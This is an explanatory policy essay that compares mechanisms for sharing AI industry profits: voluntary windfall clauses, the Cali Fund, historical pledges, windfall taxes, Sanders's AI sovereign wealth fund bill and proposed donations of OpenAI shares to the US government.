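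When governments returned to the subject in Armenia in October 2026, the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates at 1% and 0.1% and proposed a working group to develop the scheme further. It also allowed the fund to make early payments once it held $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the average pace of contributions so far.

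Landry thinks it is too soon to call the fund a failure. A windfall clause also has an advantage over the fund, which asks for money now, out of ordinary profits, when O'Keefe and colleagues would expect companies to refuse. But once a windfall arrived, a signatory with a non-binding pledge would be in the same position as a drug company today, facing a large bill that its competitors do not have to pay.

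### Which promises were kept?

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Binding? | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Minière | Nothing agreed in advance | No | Nothing |
| 5 percent club | Any yearly profit | No | Total unknown |
| Newman's Own | Any profit | Yes, because the charity owns the company | More than $600 million |
| Google | Nothing specified | No | $90 million in 2005; later total unclear |
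| Mastercard Foundation | None; the shares changed hands at once | Yes | Shares worth about $40 billion in early 2024 |
| Giving Pledge | The signer's choice, up to death | No | About $206 billion from the original signers |
| Founders Pledge | Sale of the founder's shares | Yes | About $1 billion |
| Norway's oil fund | Any oil and gas income | Yes, by law | Fund worth about $2 trillion |
| Marlins stadium | Sale of the team at a profit | Yes | $4.2 million |
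| WHO influenza framework | A yearly fee; vaccine in a pandemic | Yes | More than $200 million in fees |
| Cali Fund | Any yearly profit or revenue | No | $7,085 |

A legal obligation clearly helps, but it does not fully explain how much people gave. The Marlins' owner had a binding contract and paid very little, while the signers of the Giving Pledge have no legal obligation and have given more than all the other private donors in the table combined. However, they had far more to give, and most of their donations went to their own foundations.

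Timing and ownership matter at least as much. Mastercard gave away its shares when they were cheap, so nobody had to ask it for $40 billion later. The Newman's Own Foundation owns its company, so it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Mastercard's gift supports O'Keefe's later proposal that a developer should issue shares to a trust when it signs a clause. If the developer instead promises to pay cash in a distant year, the hardest step comes when it has the most to lose by taking it.

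Norway and the WHO could also withhold something that companies needed. An oil company without a licence could not drill, and a vaccine maker that refused the WHO's terms could not get samples from WHO laboratories. The Cali Fund has nothing comparable to withhold, because anyone can download the genetic data for free. This probably explains much of the difference between the two international schemes, although the WHO also asks for much smaller sums each year.

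Eleven cases are too few to support a reliable rule, and they are not a random sample. O'Keefe and his co-authors picked theirs to show that the idea had respectable precedents, and successful foundations are easier to find than forgotten promises. None of the cases comes close to a windfall clause in size. No private company in the table has had to hand over even $1 billion a year under a voluntary promise. The American tobacco companies agreed to pay an average of about $8 billion a year, but only after the states had sued them.

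A charity that asked an AI developer to sign a windfall clause would have little to bargain with beyond publicity. Governments have much more, since they buy AI systems, approve data centres and control the export of advanced chips. A government could make signing a condition of a purchase, an approval or an export licence, much as the WHO attaches conditions to its virus samples. The developer would then have a strong reason to sign, but its promise would no longer be purely voluntary.

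## Would taxes or public ownership do the job better?

A government can tax a company's profits without its consent, so a tax would cover developers that refused to sign a windfall clause and suppliers, such as Nvidia, that had not been asked to sign one. O’Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax is often more legitimate than a private scheme, because elected representatives decide on it. They also think companies might comply with a tax more reliably than with a clause.

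Their case for a clause is mainly political. They doubted that governments would pass a global tax, whereas people could start asking companies for a voluntary commitment straight away. Companies might also prefer a clause, since a gift earns more goodwill than paying a tax. And a company that already had its windfall could lobby hard against a new tax.

A legislature can also act early, which weakens the point about lobbying. Congress could pass a tax now on profits above 1% of gross world product, and it would cost companies no more on average than a clause with the same rates. But a later Congress could repeal the tax, and a company earning such profits would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal. The company could not cancel a windfall clause that way, because the clause is a contract and ending it would require the distributor's consent.

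The better argument for a clause is that it could benefit people outside the company's home country. Suppose the United States taxed the company that earns $2 trillion and collected $174 billion, the same amount as under the clause. Divided equally among Americans, that would be about $500 each. If a distributor divided it equally among everyone in the world, each person would get $21. American voters would understandably prefer the tax, but the other 96% of humanity might get nothing from it.

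In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a plan to share taxes on large companies across borders, negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would have let governments tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue, according to where their customers were. At Nvidia's current rate of profit, that quarter would be about $66 billion a year. Taxed at 21%, it would raise about $14 billion, nearly eight times what Nvidia would owe under the 2020 brackets. But the plan never took effect, largely because it needed American support, and it offered little to countries with few customers. This supports O'Keefe's doubts about a global tax.

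### Could a tax replace the clause payment?

O'Keefe and his co-authors would let a fair global tax replace some or all of the clause payment, but not a poorly designed national one. Most real taxes would fall between the two, and they admit it would be very difficult to define the difference in a contract written decades earlier. They suggest that the signatory could instead petition an independent global body of legal and ethical experts, which would judge the tax once it existed. But this would give the company another way to avoid the payment, because it could lobby its government for a mild tax and then ask the experts to accept it as a replacement. Whoever appointed the experts would also have influence over hundreds of billions of dollars.

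A narrower rule would be easier to apply. The clause could give the company credit only for tax money that its government passed on to the distributor. If the company owed $174 billion and paid a new $100 billion tax, and the government passed on $10 billion of it, the company would still owe $164 billion. This would protect people in other countries, but the company would pay $264 billion in total, or 13% of its profit, on top of ordinary corporate tax.

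### Is it a mistake to tax profits at all?

Some economists argue that the ideal rate of corporate tax is zero. Since the 2020 windfall function works much like a corporate tax, O'Keefe and his co-authors treat this as an objection to the clause too. Profits belong to shareholders, many of whom are not rich. If a clause took a tenth of a company's value, a retired teacher with $5,000 of its shares in her pension would lose $500, and a founder with $100 billion of shares would lose $10 billion. A tax on wealthy individuals could spare the teacher. Workers also appear to bear some of the cost of corporate taxes.

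O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that the clause is an imperfect way to reach wealthy shareholders and say it should supplement, not replace, taxes on individuals. They also argue that it should be easier to get commitments from companies than from everyone who might become rich by owning their shares, because only a few companies could earn a windfall and companies care about their reputations.

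The objection has another weakness for a government, because the United States generally taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells. A founder who keeps $100 billion of shares and borrows against them for living expenses can avoid the tax for life. Unless this rule changed, abolishing corporate tax would leave much of an AI windfall untaxed.

### How have windfall taxes performed?

In 1980, as the US government was removing price controls on American oil, Congress introduced a "windfall profit tax" to capture some of the producers' gains. It was charged on each barrel rather than on profits, at up to 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price. If the base price was $15 and the barrel sold for $35, the government could take up to $14.

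Salvatore Lazzari, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the tax's results in 2006. Official forecasts had put gross revenue at $393 billion, but the tax raised only about $80 billion. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, so net revenue was about $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $175 billion. Revenue fell short mainly because oil prices fell when forecasters had expected them to rise. Lazzari estimated that the tax had reduced American oil production by between 1% and 8%. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

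A tax on windfalls should raise little when there is no windfall, so low revenue doesn't prove that the tax failed. But it does show the danger of promising the money in advance. A government that planned a basic income around forecasts of AI profits could end up with a fifth of what it needed, and so could an organization distributing money from a windfall clause.

European governments introduced similar taxes when energy prices soared in 2022. The European Commission hoped that a levy on fossil fuel companies and a cap on electricity generators' revenues would raise about €140 billion, but prices soon fell and governments collected far less. Italy had already introduced its own levy, based on companies' VAT records instead of their profits. It expected to raise more than €10 billion, but many companies refused to pay, and it had collected less than €3 billion by the end of the year. Italy's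 constitutional court later struck down part of the levy.

Britain expected its levy on oil and gas producers to raise about £5 billion in the first year, but collected about £2.6 billion in the 2022–23 tax year. Companies could deduct a generous allowance for new investment, and Shell said in October 2022 that it had not yet paid anything because it was investing so much.

Governments therefore face many of the same problems as a distributor would in defining profit and limiting deductions. These taxes were disappointing, but they raised billions within months from companies that had never agreed to pay, while the voluntary Cali Fund has raised almost nothing.

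### Sanders's plan to take half of each company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own a large part of the AI industry. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. He introduced a bill on 18 June 2026.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to transfer half its equity to a federal fund, according to a summary of the bill. Existing companies would owe the shares 90 days after the bill became law. The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so it would reach many suppliers as well as developers. A company with a billion shares could comply by issuing another billion to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's stake.

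A seven-person commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A 5 per cent payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person, so the direct payments would leave very little for services.

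A $7 trillion fund would also require companies worth $14 trillion. In June, private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and SpaceX was likely to go public at well over $1 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Half of all three would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Most of the fund would have to come from larger companies such as Google and Microsoft, which would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. The telephone company AT&T took nearly two years to break itself up in the 1980s.

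It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay very small dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its half of each company would shrink to about a quarter after 14 years. Cameron concludes that the fund cannot keep both its influence and its income. That is a little too strong, because an owner of half the shares could press for higher dividends, though these would leave the companies less to invest.

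A government that owned half of a company would bear half of any loss in its value, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. If share prices fell by 40%, the fund would lose $2.8 trillion, and the yearly payment would drop to about $600. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the drop would still hurt people who had come to depend on the money.

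The threshold is another problem, because a start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half its equity. Investors who expected it to reach the threshold would pay only about half as much for its shares. Policy analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved overseas if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders were the same, but this rule might not cover a company that started abroad.

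Shareholders would probably challenge the law as well. O'Keefe and his co-authors warned that if the US government acquired companies' shares, courts might treat this as a "taking" of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, but a court might not accept that label.

Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. His argument from humanity's collective knowledge also supports sharing the proceeds with people outside the United States, which the bill would not do.

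### The stakes that OpenAI and Trump have discussed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a milder form of public ownership, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea as a way to offset the shift of income from workers to owners.

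The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. This is an advantage over a windfall clause, because the fund could still gain if competition kept developers' profits low and their customers profited instead.

A writer for Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy. In July, Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had since made a more concrete offer, proposing to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to the US government. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds that Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about this.

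President Donald Trump has promised that "the public will become very rich" (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), but the reported offer of 5% of OpenAI would not achieve that. The stake was worth $42.5 billion at June's valuation, and a fund that paid out 5% of that each year could give each American about $6 annually. If Anthropic and SpaceX gave the same percentage, the payment would rise to about $20. OpenAI's gift would also cost the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that is supposed to benefit all of humanity, about $10 billion by diluting its stake.

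The plan's status is uncertain. Cameron quotes Trump telling TIME in October only that he "might" take stakes in AI companies, and cites a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied having such a plan. PYMNTS notes that nobody has settled whether the money would go to the Treasury or to a separate fund. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that no formal fund exists and that the president cannot create one by executive order (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

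Trump has already acquired stakes in other companies. He told Fortune (2026) that he had asked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, for 10% of the chipmaker "for free", and that Tan had agreed. Two weeks before the deal was announced in August 2025, Trump had publicly demanded Tan's resignation. Intel also received about $9 billion in grants that the government had already promised it. A company's donation of shares is hardly voluntary when the government receiving them has so much power over it.

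Zuckerman mentions a common objection to an American wealth fund, that the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money to invest. The objection applies if the government buys shares, but not if companies donate them.

### Can a government regulate what it owns?

DeHaven's main objection applies to both Sanders's plan and Trump's. He argues that the government cannot neutrally buy from, tax, investigate or prosecute AI companies that it partly owns. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

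The conflict grows with the government's stake. A safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion, compared with $70 billion if the government owned 5% of the same companies. Taxes create some of this conflict too, since a government that collects 21% of a company's profits loses money when those profits fall.

Sanders would reply that the commission's job is to protect the public. He wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and the bill would require the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as the fund's solvency. The commission's votes might stop a dangerous decision sooner than a lawsuit could. But if the commission slowed the companies down, their shares would probably fall and the yearly payments would shrink. Cameron asks why the government should go to such trouble when it can regulate AI companies directly.

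In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) worries that the government would never let the companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could still do so with other money. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may see a public stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If he is right, donating a 5% stake could be a cheap way for a company to protect the other 95%.

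A fund that owned half of every developer might also have less reason to want them to compete. If one developer cut its prices to take customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. O'Keefe and his co-authors expected large stakes in competing developers to attract antitrust scrutiny for similar reasons. However, shared ownership might make the race to build advanced AI safer, because a developer's owners would mind a loss less if they also owned part of the winner.

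A windfall clause largely avoids the conflict because the distributor does not regulate anyone, but people who expect payments might still press their governments to regulate the company less strictly.

### How the options compare

| | Windfall tax | Sanders's bill | Donated shares | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Every company within the law's reach | Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales | Companies that agree to donate | Companies that sign |
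| When does money flow? | When profits pass a legal threshold | Every year, at 5% of the fund's value | When the fund receives dividends or sells shares | When profits pass 0.1% of GWP, but mostly above 1% |
| Who benefits? | Mainly the taxing country | Americans | Americans | Potentially everyone |
| How can it end? | Repeal | A new law to sell or return the shares | The government sells the shares | The distributor agrees, or the company escapes in court |

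A public stake may be harder to undo than a tax. Congress can repeal a tax by ending future payments, but it would have to dispose of $7 trillion of shares, and voters would notice if it gave them back to the previous owners. Selling the shares would be easier to defend. Britain began producing North Sea oil within a few years of Norway, but its government sold its shares in the oil companies BP and Britoil during the 1980s and used the money for ordinary spending.
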